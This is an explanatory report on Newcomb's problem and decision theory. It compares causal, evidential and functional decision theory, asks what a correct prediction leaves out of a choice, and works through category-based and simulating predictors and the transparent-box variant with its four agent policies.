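# Newcomb's problem with an agent that can partly simulate its predictor: what a prediction leaves out of a choice

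## Newcomb's problem and the question of what a correct prediction leaves out

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. An agent faces two boxes. One is see-through and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast which the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The contents can no longer change. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

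The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Many later writers call the predictor Omega. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing holds the prediction fixed and compares the two choices. The prediction has already been made, and whatever it was, an agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than an agent who takes one. The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. A reliable predictor will usually have filled the box if the agent takes one and left it empty if the agent takes both, so one-boxers mostly get $1,000,000 and two-boxers mostly get $1,000.

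The predictor does not have to be very accurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. Let R be the probability that the prediction is right, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the expected payoffs as R × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. At R = 0.9 these are $900,000 and $101,000, and one-boxing stays ahead for any R above 0.5005.

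Whether two-boxing wins in every column of the payoff table depends on how the columns are labeled. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, redraw the table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the predictor is correct, and $1,001,000 rather than nothing if the predictor is mistaken, so it no longer wins in both columns. The problem and the payoffs are the same, but the table no longer provides an argument for two-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright do not think this settles the problem. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule such influence out.

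Three decision theories recur below. An agent following causal decision theory picks the act with the best causal consequences. It takes both boxes, since no act can now change what is in them. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news to learn of, so it takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed the theory of that name, under which an agent chooses the output of its own decision procedure that would have the best results, counting the effect on anyone who has modelled that procedure. This agent also takes one box.

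Neal notes that there is still no consensus on Newcomb's problem after fifty-seven years. Philosophers disagree even when the predictor is perfect. Some hold that if the forecast is certain to be right, the agent is choosing between a million and a thousand. Paul Weirich replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* that a one-boxer who was certain of the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Neal leaves the perfect predictor out of his analysis because he does not see how one could exist in the real world, or how anyone facing it could be sure it was perfect. The question in this section does concern a perfect predictor, but we can ask it without deciding how many boxes to take.

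### Which box is transparent

The word "transparent" causes confusion in this literature. In the standard problem, as most people now tell it, only the $1,000 box is transparent, and the agent learns nothing about the forecast by looking into it. Schmidtz and Wright point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original. The "transparent Newcomb problem", which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, is a different problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing and so can see what the predictor forecast.

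The agent's knowledge of the forecast is what matters, and seeing into a transparent box is only one way to get it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes ignorance part of the problem by specifying that the agent "does not know which prediction has been made." Making the box opaque does not guarantee this ignorance. Neal discusses a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she has just heard her classmates scoff at someone for taking one box, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty without looking inside. Neal therefore treats the story as essentially the version with two transparent boxes.

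### Coarser and finer variables

In June 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the interview podcast AXRP, asked a question about Newcomb's problem to Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. The question uses the idea of coarser and finer variables.

A football match has a final score and a result (home win, draw or away win). Anyone who knows the score can work out the result, but not the reverse, since 1–0 and 4–2 are both home wins. The result is therefore the coarser variable and the score the finer one. The result is also a lossy abstraction of the score, because it omits details of the score that can't be recovered. Not every pair of variables can be ordered this way. The total number of goals is neither coarser nor finer than the result, since 2–1 and 1–2 have the same total but different results, while 1–0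 and 3–0 have the same result but different totals.

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines "finer" and "coarser" in terms of partitions. A partition divides a set of possible outcomes into non-overlapping parts that together cover the whole set. A variable corresponds to a partition with one part for each of the variable's values. Partition X is finer than partition Y, and Y is coarser than X, if any two outcomes that share a part of X also share a part of Y.

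On this definition, every partition is both finer and coarser than itself, so a variable can be coarser than another without losing information. It loses information only when its partition groups together two outcomes that the finer partition separates.

### What Filan asked and Garrabrant answered

The interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, discussed Garrabrant's framework for reasoning about time and cause. Part of his motive was a circle that appears whenever an agent plans. The agent's model of what will happen leads to its choice, and the choice leads to the events that the model represents. Garrabrant suspected that such circles come from treating a variable and an abstract copy of it as one thing. If the two are kept distinct, and the coarser copy comes no later than the more refined variable, perhaps the steps can be put in a linear order.

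Filan applied Garrabrant's account to Newcomb's problem. The abstract variable would be Omega's prediction of what Filan does, as distinct from what Filan actually does. If Omega always predicts correctly, Filan asked, "In what way is this abstraction lossy?" What information does actually taking one box or two contain that the prediction did not?

Garrabrant replied that if Omega predicts Filan completely correctly, there is really just one variable, which is what Filan does. It goes into both how Omega fills the boxes and what Filan chooses, and it sits "at one point in logical time." Logical time orders facts by what depends on what. The contents of the box depend on what Filan does, so what Filan does comes first in logical time, even though the box was full or empty long before by the clock. For Garrabrant, this mismatch between the two orderings is the only reason the plain problem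 feels circular.

An earlier passage of the interview helps to explain why one variable is enough. Garrabrant holds that there is nothing real about a variable beyond the information it carries. If X and X′ are exact copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask whether some third thing depends on X or on X′. A prediction that matches the choice in every possible case is a copy in just this sense. (Someone who thinks that variables are real things with places in a causal diagram will want two of them here, one in the predictor's notes and one in the agent's hands, and nothing in the interview refutes that view.)

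The answer is narrower than what Garrabrant had written five weeks earlier in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021). There he used Newcomb's problem as an example of why different levels of description are needed, because an abstract model of the action comes causally before the boxes are filled, and coarse versions of a structure have to come at a different time from refined ones. He made no exception for a perfect predictor. The two statements are consistent if "the action" in the essay means the action in all its detail, not just whether the agent takes one box or two, but Garrabrant did not say this explicitly.

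In the rest of his reply, Garrabrant said the need for abstraction arises once the simulation runs both ways, with Filan partially simulating Omega and learning something about the coming prediction. Omega had previously been "opaque" to Filan (here the word describes the predictor, not a box). Now Filan's action can depend on a fact about that same action, which creates a real loop. Garrabrant gave two reasons why a prediction that the agent can inspect in this way has to be lossy.

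One problem with showing an agent a prediction of itself is that the agent could diagonalise against it, which means reading the prediction and doing the opposite. The other is that the prediction cannot include every detail of the agent's program trace, the complete step-by-step record of its computation. If the agent examines the prediction, the examining is part of the computation, so the prediction is inside the trace and cannot reproduce all of it. The trace can contain something more abstract, such as a prediction or a proof about what Filan will do, and the full trace then describes the same thing in more detail.

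Garrabrant gave both reasons in a single spoken sentence, but they are quite different. Diagonalising can make the prediction false, whereas lack of room limits how much detail even a true prediction can carry. An agent far too small to hold its own trace might still willingly do exactly as predicted. While Omega is hidden, the prediction is compared with a single bit, one box or two, but once Filan can look, it is compared with the whole program trace. A one-bit prediction omits almost all of that trace whether or not the agent ever sees the prediction, so it is not obvious from the reply alone whether inspection creates the loss or only makes an existing loss matter.

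In the interview, Garrabrant gives perfect accuracy as his reason for settling for one variable. A common summary of the exchange says instead that accuracy makes the abstraction lossy. The cases that follow test the claim in that summary.

### Three ways a prediction can fall short

"Lossy" and "leaves out" can describe several largely unrelated failings. The three-part division below is this report's own, not Filan's or Garrabrant's, and the later sections use it.

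A prediction can be wrong, as when the predictor forecasts that the agent will take one box and the agent takes two. The predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe errs about once in a hundred times. If a predictor sometimes errs, the agent's choice does not determine what the forecast was, so the forecast is not a coarser version of the choice.

A prediction can be right and still omit how the agent reached the choice. Suppose one agent takes one box after spending an hour calculating expected payoffs, and another does so because they don't want to carry two. The correct forecast is the same for both. Yudkowsky and Soares rest part of their case for one-boxing on this feature. They answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people by arguing that the predictor acts only on a forecast of the decision, not on how the agent reaches it, so anyone who predictably takes one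 box gets the money. Here the forecast is less detailed than a trace of the agent's program.

A prediction can also be about what the agent would do in a situation that may not arise. In the version with two transparent boxes, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, the predictor supplies the million only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind "upon seeing that both boxes are full." If an agent would take both boxes on seeing them full, a perfect predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so the agent never sees two full boxes. The forecast is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the agent will take one box or both when the million is missing. An onlooker who sees an agent take only the million-dollar box can't infer the forecast from that alone, since some agents would do so only on finding that box empty. Neither the forecast nor the choice therefore determines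 the other. Given a perfect predictor, the agent's policy determines both, where a policy is the rule that gives the agent's choice for each thing it might see.

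## A hidden prediction behind an opaque box

When the forecast is hidden, a more accurate predictor raises the average payoff from one-boxing, and its forecast gives more information about the choice. We can calculate both effects exactly.

The 50.05% threshold given earlier is a special case. Let R again be the predictor's accuracy, and write M for the prize in the opaque box and K for the prize in the transparent one. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when

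R × M > K + (1 − R) × M, which rearranges to R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. If the opaque box could hold ten times as much as the transparent one, the threshold would be 55%. The threshold matters only to an evidential agent, since a causal agent takes both boxes at any R.

To measure how much the prediction says about the choice, suppose that half of all agents take one box and half take both. Someone who knows nothing else about an agent is then uncertain of its choice by exactly one bit. Someone who also knows the prediction still has some uncertainty, given by

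H(R) = −R log₂ R − (1 − R) log₂ (1 − R),

so the prediction supplies 1 − H(R) bits. At R = 0.9, H(R) is 0.47 and the prediction supplies 0.53 bits.

| Accuracy | Expected payoff, one box | Expected payoff, both boxes | Information about the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | less than 0.000001 bits |
| 70% | $700,000 | $301,000 | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | 0.53 bits |
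| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 1 bit |

At the payoff threshold, the prediction gives almost no information about the choice. That little information is enough to change the result of the evidential calculation only because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

The prediction leaves out H(R) bits of the choice, which falls from 0.47 at 90% accuracy to 0.08 at 99% and zero at 100%. On this measure, greater accuracy reduces loss, contrary to the common summary of Garrabrant's answer, which says that accuracy makes the abstraction lossy. The figures for 90% and 99% depend on the even split. If nine agents in ten took both boxes, the choice would contain only 0.47 bits. A perfect prediction would still supply all of them, so the zero at 100% doesn't depend on the split. The measure doesn't account for how the agent reached its choice, but the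 payoffs don't depend on that either.

### One fact with two effects

In Garrabrant's account of the perfect predictor, one fact settles both what goes in the box and what the agent takes. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this need not involve backward causation, though it can sound as if it does. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that each compute 6288 + 1048 will both display 7336 because they compute the same sum, though neither affects the other. If the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, in its mind or on a computer, the model and the agent are related in the same way.

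Causal and functional decision theory differ in how they diagram the problem. In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to its act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the box. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the act directly in its model and cuts the arrow leading into it. The prediction doesn't change, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

The functional version replaces the predisposition with a variable for the output of the agent's decision procedure. The agent sets that variable instead, so the act and the prediction change together. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, setting the output to "one box" gives a 0.99 chance that the opaque box is full, and setting it to "both" gives a 0.01 chance.

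The remaining 1% comes from a separate variable for whether the predictor is right this time. If the predictor is always right, the diagram still has three nodes, but the act and the prediction always match the procedure's output. Garrabrant would count all three as one variable. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether a procedure's output exists in its own right, and the payoffs don't depend on the answer.

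In this picture, if the procedure in fact outputs "one box", then asking what would happen if it output "both" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 came to 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for deciding what else would change in such a case. They take the diagram as given and say that working out such diagrams from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

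MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the case with an extra layer. Each ordinary variable gets a "mechanism" variable, which sets how the ordinary one behaves. The mechanism behind the agent's decision is its decision rule. The mechanism behind the prediction is the predictor's way of forecasting, and an arrow runs to it from the decision rule. The link between choice and prediction therefore passes through the upper layer, and all three decision theories can use the same graph:

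- An evidential agent conditions on its decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, the rule about the prediction, and the prediction about the money.
- A causal agent sets its decision by hand, which cuts the link to the rule, so the decision carries no news about the box.
- A functional agent sets the rule itself.

While the prediction is hidden, the agent has nothing to respond to, so a deterministic rule is simply "take one" or "take both". The rule, the decision and a perfect prediction are then the same bit in three places. (Ordinary causal graphs have more trouble when one variable is a coarse copy of another, which is one reason for the finite factored sets described later.)

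### A predictor that works from categories

These diagrams don't show how the predictor makes its prediction. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the debate has gone on so long because it lacks a concrete method, so he supplies two.

One of them needs only existing technology. The predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, and finds out what share of each category takes one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a large category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a small category in which 55% do. A predictor that always forecasts the more common choice in each category is right about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both groups, it must randomise, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9%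 of the large one. It is then right 77% of the time for each group.

The predictor has to deceive some people to find out the percentages. What people say about an imaginary million may not match what they would do with a real one, so the predictor runs a sham version on a sample of people, with faked evidence of its accuracy. If their choices don't allow the accuracy it advertised, it tries a lower figure on new people, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it advertises. Neal thinks the figure would probably settle above 50.05%, but he accepts that only a trial could show this.

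The nearest thing to a trial is an experiment that Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but the experimenters later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

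Such a prediction stays hidden only if the agent doesn't know too much, as with the philosophy student described earlier. If the agent knows its category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for that category, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box. Neal therefore requires that, given the agent's choice, nothing else it knows alters the probability that the prediction is right. An agent with no idea of its own category meets this condition exactly. Partial knowledge can change the probability. For example, suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time, and an agent knows it is in a category containing a fifth of the population but has no idea how people in either category choose. It should then estimate the probability that the prediction is right at about 63%.

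### Why Neal takes both boxes here

Neal argues that the rational choice against this predictor is to take both boxes, because choice and prediction are connected only through whatever made the agent the kind of person it is. He illustrates this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. The participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it makes. An agent that considers itself typical will treat its own choice as a sign of what the majority does. If it takes one box, it should be 80% confident that the box is full, so evidential decision theory favours one-boxing, as in the original problem. But because everyone's opaque box has the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

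The usual taunt against two-boxers, that they are clever but poor, fails in this case. One-boxers do average more in the two-category example, about $770,000 against $231,000, but only because more of them come from the small category, where every box is full. Taking one box doesn't move anyone into that category. Within each category, two-boxers average $1,000 more. In the large category, for example, every box has a 13.9% chance of being full, so one-boxers average $139,000 and two-boxers $140,000.

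A one-boxer can reply that the agent doesn't know its category, and that its choice is the best evidence it has. Neal answers that if the agent would take both boxes after learning the causes of its choice, whatever they were, it should take both without knowing them. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, rejects this step. He argues that once the agent knows the causes, its choice is no longer evidence about the box, so different acts can be rational before and after it learns them.

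Neal responds with a version of a standard example in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Suppose everyone wants to smoke, and the lesion works by affecting how people make decisions. An agent following evidential decision theory would refrain from smoking, yet it would apparently pay to find out whether it had the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. Neal considers this clearly irrational. I think the category arithmetic is the stronger argument, since it doesn't depend on the one-boxer accepting any claim about what an agent should do after a test it hasn't taken.

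The category predictor is a poor example of an abstraction that leaves out part of a choice, because its forecast is a separate variable and not a coarse version of the choice. The forecast depends on the agent's category and sometimes on a random draw. Two members of the small category who choose differently get the same forecast.

### Can anyone predict a person perfectly?

More categories would raise the accuracy, but Neal doubts that statistics could ever take it to something like 99.99%. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory surfaces, or on whether their pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. The details that matter are also unique to each brain, so their effects can't be predicted from data on other people. He concludes that a nearly perfect predictor would have to measure the participant's brain in detail, then simulate the participant's thoughts and the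 room they occur in. Predictors could fall anywhere between these two methods, and a later section looks at a range of weaker and stronger ones.

Even a simulation might not be perfect, because quantum physics prevents a predictor from copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. In a classical world, the predictor could in principle measure every particle as precisely as it liked and calculate what would happen next. A perfect simulation would also require the deliberation room to be completely isolated from the outside world. Thinking may depend only on coarse features of the brain, which a predictor could measure without doing much damage, but this is still an open question. Neal guesses that a simulation could produce a conscious being very like the participant, but that for some people this being would still have a significant chance of choosing differently.

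The obstacle disappears for a program on an ordinary digital computer. A predictor can copy the program exactly, run the copy on a faster machine with the same inputs, and read the output. Neal mentions this case but sets it aside because his subject is how human beings should decide. This case is the natural setting for Garrabrant's answer, which was about program traces.

### Why simulation changes the causal answer

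Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is itself conscious. The simulated participant then has the same kinds of thoughts as the real one, and neither can tell which of the two it is. (Scott Aaronson and Neal had each made this point about Newcomb's problem in the 2000s.)

This uncertainty reverses the advice of causal decision theory. If the agent is the real participant, taking one box rather than two costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, its "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. With equal chances of being either, the expected gain from one-boxing is

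½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

R doesn't appear in this sum. Evidential decision theory also favours one box, by $999,000 × R. At high accuracy that is nearly twice as much, because an evidential agent also treats its choice as evidence about what the other participant does.

The argument works only if the simulated participant cares what happens to the real one. A participant that cares only about itself gains nothing from its choice if it is simulated, so it should decide as though it were real, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure it isn't that person. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who denies that simulations are conscious, because that person knows they are real. Neal says they should treat the simulation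 like any other statistical method. One might also object that Newcomb's problem requires the agent to know that it is facing real boxes that the predictor has already filled. Neal accepts that on this reading a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible.

He accepts causal decision theory in both cases, taking two boxes against the category predictor and one against the simulator. He reaches one-boxing by counting the two participants separately and leaving the agent uncertain which one it is, without assuming that there is a single fact about what the agent does.

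### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't simulate someone perfectly might run several simulations, with random variation standing in for what it couldn't measure, and go with the majority. Neal works through the case of three simulations when participants can also randomise deliberately. Suppose that the real participant and all three simulated ones take one box with the same probability p. The chance that at least two of the simulations take one box is

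q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real participant expects $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The best value of p is about 0.99983, which gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. With a single simulation, randomising would gain nothing, since every reduction in p would lower the chance of the million by the same amount. With three, the majority still takes one box if only one simulation takes both, so a very small chance of two-boxing barely lowers the chance of the million and sometimes wins the real participant an extra $1,000.

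A participant that can't tell whether it is real or simulated has a one-in-four chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs it $1,000. It has a three-in-four chance of being a simulation, in which case its choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected cost and gain of one-boxing balance at the same value of p as before. This value is stable because leaning further towards one-boxing makes two-boxing look better, and leaning further towards two-boxing makes one-boxing look better.

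Although eight cents is a weak reason to do anything, Neal uses the result to reject the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make one choice. All four participants have the same probability p of one-boxing, but their choices can differ, so the prediction no longer fixes what the real participant does.

### When one copy counts as a separate agent

John Wentworth, in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, approaches copies differently, by asking when it is legitimate to describe running code as an agent. This description is an abstraction that keeps a statement such as "this output maximises this goal, given this input" and discards the loops, function calls and arithmetic that produce the output.

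By Wentworth's test, an abstraction is valid if the low-level details of separate parts are independent of one another, given the high-level variables. Astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, given each star's mass, position and momentum, the details of the plasma in one star give no information about the plasma in another. If two stars happened to flare in the same way, the abstraction would still be valid, because only a systematic correlation would invalidate it.

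If two copies of one program are running and we draw a boundary around only one, the structure that the word "agent" discards is the same on both sides of the boundary. Examining one copy's code therefore reveals something about the other's, even if we already know what both copies maximise. The discarded details aren't independent, so the test fails. If the boundary encloses both copies and their source code, no matching structure remains outside it, and the description can be valid, provided that the whole system does maximise something. The result resembles functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if for all its copies. Wentworth reaches it by asking which descriptions of the system are accurate, without first asking what an agent should do.

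*Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, another of Wentworth's essays, explains why the boundary matters to the agent. An agent that plans inside the world it is modelling must identify which parts of its model its computation will change, and these may include copies of itself. The essay leaves how to treat those copies as a later question for decision theory.

Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. If we describe each run only by its choice, the two program traces remain correlated even when we know both choices, because they match at every step. Treating the agent in front of the boxes as separate from the copy therefore fails the test. With the category predictor, once we know the agent's category, we learn nothing more from the predictor's records about how this particular agent thinks, so a boundary around the agent alone is acceptable. Neal's two verdicts divide the cases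 in the same way, although his reasons are different.

Randomising can also help an abstraction pass. Given p, the choices of Neal's four participants are independent, even though their minds are built alike. Wentworth notes that an agent might sometimes want to randomise to make the details of one copy independent of another's.

He also raises a serious objection to his own proposal, which is that the payoff depends on what each copy outputs for a given input, not on how it computes the output. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on only two bits, what the copy chose and what the agent chooses. The matching traces are a leak in the abstraction, but it isn't clear that the leak affects anything the agent cares about. Wentworth compares abstractions to a subway map of New York, which leaves out almost everything about the city and is still correct in an important sense. A one-bit prediction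 could also be correct in that sense, despite what it leaves out.

A further difficulty is that two programs might compute the same function without sharing any structure. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since their two calculators may have different designs. If a predictor worked out the agent's choice without copying the agent, the test would find no matching code. Under functional decision theory, however, its forecast would still depend on what the agent's procedure outputs. Wentworth acknowledges the problem and defers to Abram Demski's argument that decision theory should deal with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, not with every accidental match.

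He tentatively answers the objection about the leak with an argument he calls "hand-wavy". An agent that doesn't yet know what it will output can still know that the other program has the same code, and so infer that the two outputs will match. The internal details then matter after all, as evidence about the choices. The argument works only if the agent doesn't know its own output, because otherwise the agent could diagonalise. An opaque box keeps the agent from knowing its output, at least until the agent has made up its mind.

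## A visible prediction in two transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the million is there, so it knows the forecast before it chooses. It can then respond differently to a full box and an empty one, which it could not do when the box was opaque. Depending on how the agent responds to each, even a perfect predictor may have two correct forecasts to choose from, or none.

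The variant is almost as old as the debate over Newcomb's problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces it to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper set out an early form of causal decision theory. In their version, the agent takes the contents of the opaque box and finds out what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Greene also describes a version without boxes, adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist offers someone a thousand-dollar bill. If he predicted that they would refuse it, he has already paid a million dollars into their bank account. He tells them whether the million is there before they decide.

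Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) presented the problem with two transparent boxes and was more exact about what the predictor has to predict. (In some older work "transparent" means something else. Greene points out that Broome, Gauthier and Parfit use it to describe an agent whom others can predict.)

### Four policies and two filling rules

The agent sees either that the million is there or that it isn't, and in each case it can take one box or both, so it has four possible policies. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, calls agents with these policies one-boxers, two-boxers, conformists and rebels. The one-boxer and the two-boxer ignore what they see. The conformist takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. The rebel takes both if the million is there and only the empty box if it isn't.

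Each policy's payoff depends on the rule for filling the box, and writers state this rule differently. In one version, the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent in fact takes one box. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes roughly this version, although its predictor is very reliable but not perfect. In Gary Drescher's version, the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent would take one box on seeing it full. The predictor can apply this rule by working out what the agent's program would return if its input were a full box. What the agent would do on seeing an empty box doesn't affect whether the predictor fills it.

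With a perfect predictor, the two rules give these results:

| Policy | Takes, if the box is full | Takes, if the box is empty | Payoff if the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes | Payoff if the box is full exactly when the agent would one-box on seeing it full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | one | one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | both | both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | one | both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
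| Rebel | both | one | no consistent outcome | $0 |

The rules differ only for the last two policies. The conformist takes one box if it finds the box full and both if it finds it empty. Either outcome obeys the first rule, so the rule doesn't determine whether the box is full. For the rebel, neither a full box nor an empty one obeys the first rule, because it takes both boxes when the box is full, which means the box should have been empty, and one when the box is empty, which means it should have been full.

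A little notation shows why Gary Drescher's rule avoids the trouble. Let s be the state of the box, F for full or E for empty, and let f(s) be what the agent does on seeing s. The first rule is

s = F if and only if f(s) = one box.

Here s appears on both sides, so a solution has to be a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after the agent has responded to it. The one-boxer and the two-boxer have one fixed point each, the conformist has two and the rebel has none. Gary Drescher's rule is

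s = F if and only if f(F) = one box.

The right-hand side no longer contains s. For any agent that would do something definite on seeing a full box, f(F) has a value, and that value determines how the predictor fills the box.

Under the first rule, a predictor's record can be a poor guide to its skill. It can't be wrong about a conformist, even if it fills the boxes by tossing a coin, and it can't be right about a rebel however much it knows. (The rebel is a small example of a general obstacle to showing an agent a prediction of itself, which a later section proves.)

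Dawn Drescher works out what happens if the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent in front of the boxes. A predictor that runs one simulation with the box full and another with it empty can tell all four policies apart. It still needs a default for conformists and rebels, because the first rule doesn't determine whether either should find the box full or empty. If the default is an empty box, only an agent that takes one box whatever it sees gets the million, and a conformist gets $1,000.

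A predictor can use less computation by simulating only one of the two situations. If it simulates only the full box, it can follow Gary Drescher's rule. It can't tell a conformist from a one-boxer, or a rebel from a two-boxer, but the rule doesn't require it to. A predictor could instead simulate only the empty box, and fill the real one if the simulated agent takes one box. The rebel then does better than any of the others. It takes one box in the simulation, finds a full box in reality, takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. The same policy gets nothing under Drescher's rule, even though the simulation is just as accurate, because the predictor simulates the agent's response to a full box instead of an empty one.

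Dawn Drescher also suggests letting the predictor leave both boxes empty when it recognises a rebel. If the predictor can use only the two original arrangements, any prediction it shows a rebel will be wrong. The third option lets it decline to make a forecast.

### A correct forecast followed by the opposite choice

The rebel's $0 under Gary Drescher's rule is the clearest case of a gap between a correct prediction and the actual choice. The predictor correctly works out that the rebel would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the box empty. The rebel sees the empty box and takes only that one. The prediction was still right, because it covered only what the rebel would do with a full box. It looks wrong if we shorten it to "two boxes" and compare that with what the rebel did. A commenter makes the same point under the post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations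 of the Erasure framing*.

A forecast can also match the choice and still be wrong. Suppose the predictor mistakenly expects a conformist to take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the box empty. The conformist sees the empty box and takes both. Someone who only checked whether the forecast matched the choice would record a success, even though the conformist would have taken one box if the million had been there.

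We can measure how much a visible prediction leaves out in the same way as for hidden predictions. Suppose a quarter of agents have each policy, and the predictor follows Gary Drescher's rule perfectly. One-boxers, conformists and rebels all end up taking one box, so without a forecast there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about an agent's choice. A forecast of one-boxing removes this uncertainty. A forecast of two-boxing leaves an even chance that the agent is a two-boxer, who takes both boxes, or a rebel, who takes one. Each forecast is made for half the agents, so on average half a bit of uncertainty remains, and the forecast removes only 0.31 bits. With an opaque box, a perfect forecast left no uncertainty, whatever the mix of agents.

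The policy consists of two facts, f(F) and f(E), and the forecast gives only the first. Rebels have the same forecast as two-boxers but make the same choice as one-boxers, so neither the forecast nor the choice determines the other. While the box is opaque, f(F) and f(E) have to be equal, so one variable is enough. When the agent can see inside, "what the agent does" may mean either what it would do with a full box or what it does with the box in front of it.

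This supports Garrabrant's claim that a second variable is needed when the agent learns something about the prediction, not merely when the prediction is accurate. But the agent in this case learns the prediction by looking, so it doesn't have to simulate anything. The forecast leaves a single bit unsettled, which box or boxes the agent takes, and this loss has nothing to do with program traces.

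The usual question, "You see a million dollars in the box; what should you do?", is also odd if the predictor is perfect. Under Gary Drescher's rule, two-boxers and rebels never see a real full box, so anyone who does see one will take one box. The post on the erasure framing concludes that we have to relax part of the description before there is a decision to discuss. The usual way is to let the agent be either in front of a real full box or in a simulation of that situation.

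A commenter replied with a short computer program in which two-boxing is a consistent outcome. The post's author did not claim that the program was incorrect, but wanted a reason to think it represented the problem as people state it. People usually say only that the agent sees a full box, without adding that the agent might be a simulation. After the author explained this, the two agreed that they had no real disagreement.

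### How a predictor can steer an agent

Because the conformist has two possible payoffs, the predictor has some power over it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this power. It considers a predictor that can tell an agent what it has predicted. If the agent always does the opposite, the predictor must either be inaccurate or keep the prediction to itself. If the agent would do as predicted, the predictor can control the agent's action by choosing what to tell it.

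Under the first filling rule, the predictor can show a conformist either a full box or an empty one and be right either way. A predictor that prefers to keep its money will show an empty box, and the conformist will take both boxes and leave with $1,000. The predictor hasn't lied or made a mistake, and the agent has done what it chose to do on seeing an empty box.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent has power too, because it decides how it would respond to each announcement the predictor might make. Suppose the predictor can announce any of several acts, and let f(a) now be what the agent does on hearing that it will do a. The predictor can truthfully announce a only if f(a) = a. The predictor chooses among the acts that meet this condition, but the agent's policy determines which acts those are. An agent that wants to protect itself should adopt a policy under which only its favourite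 act meets the condition.

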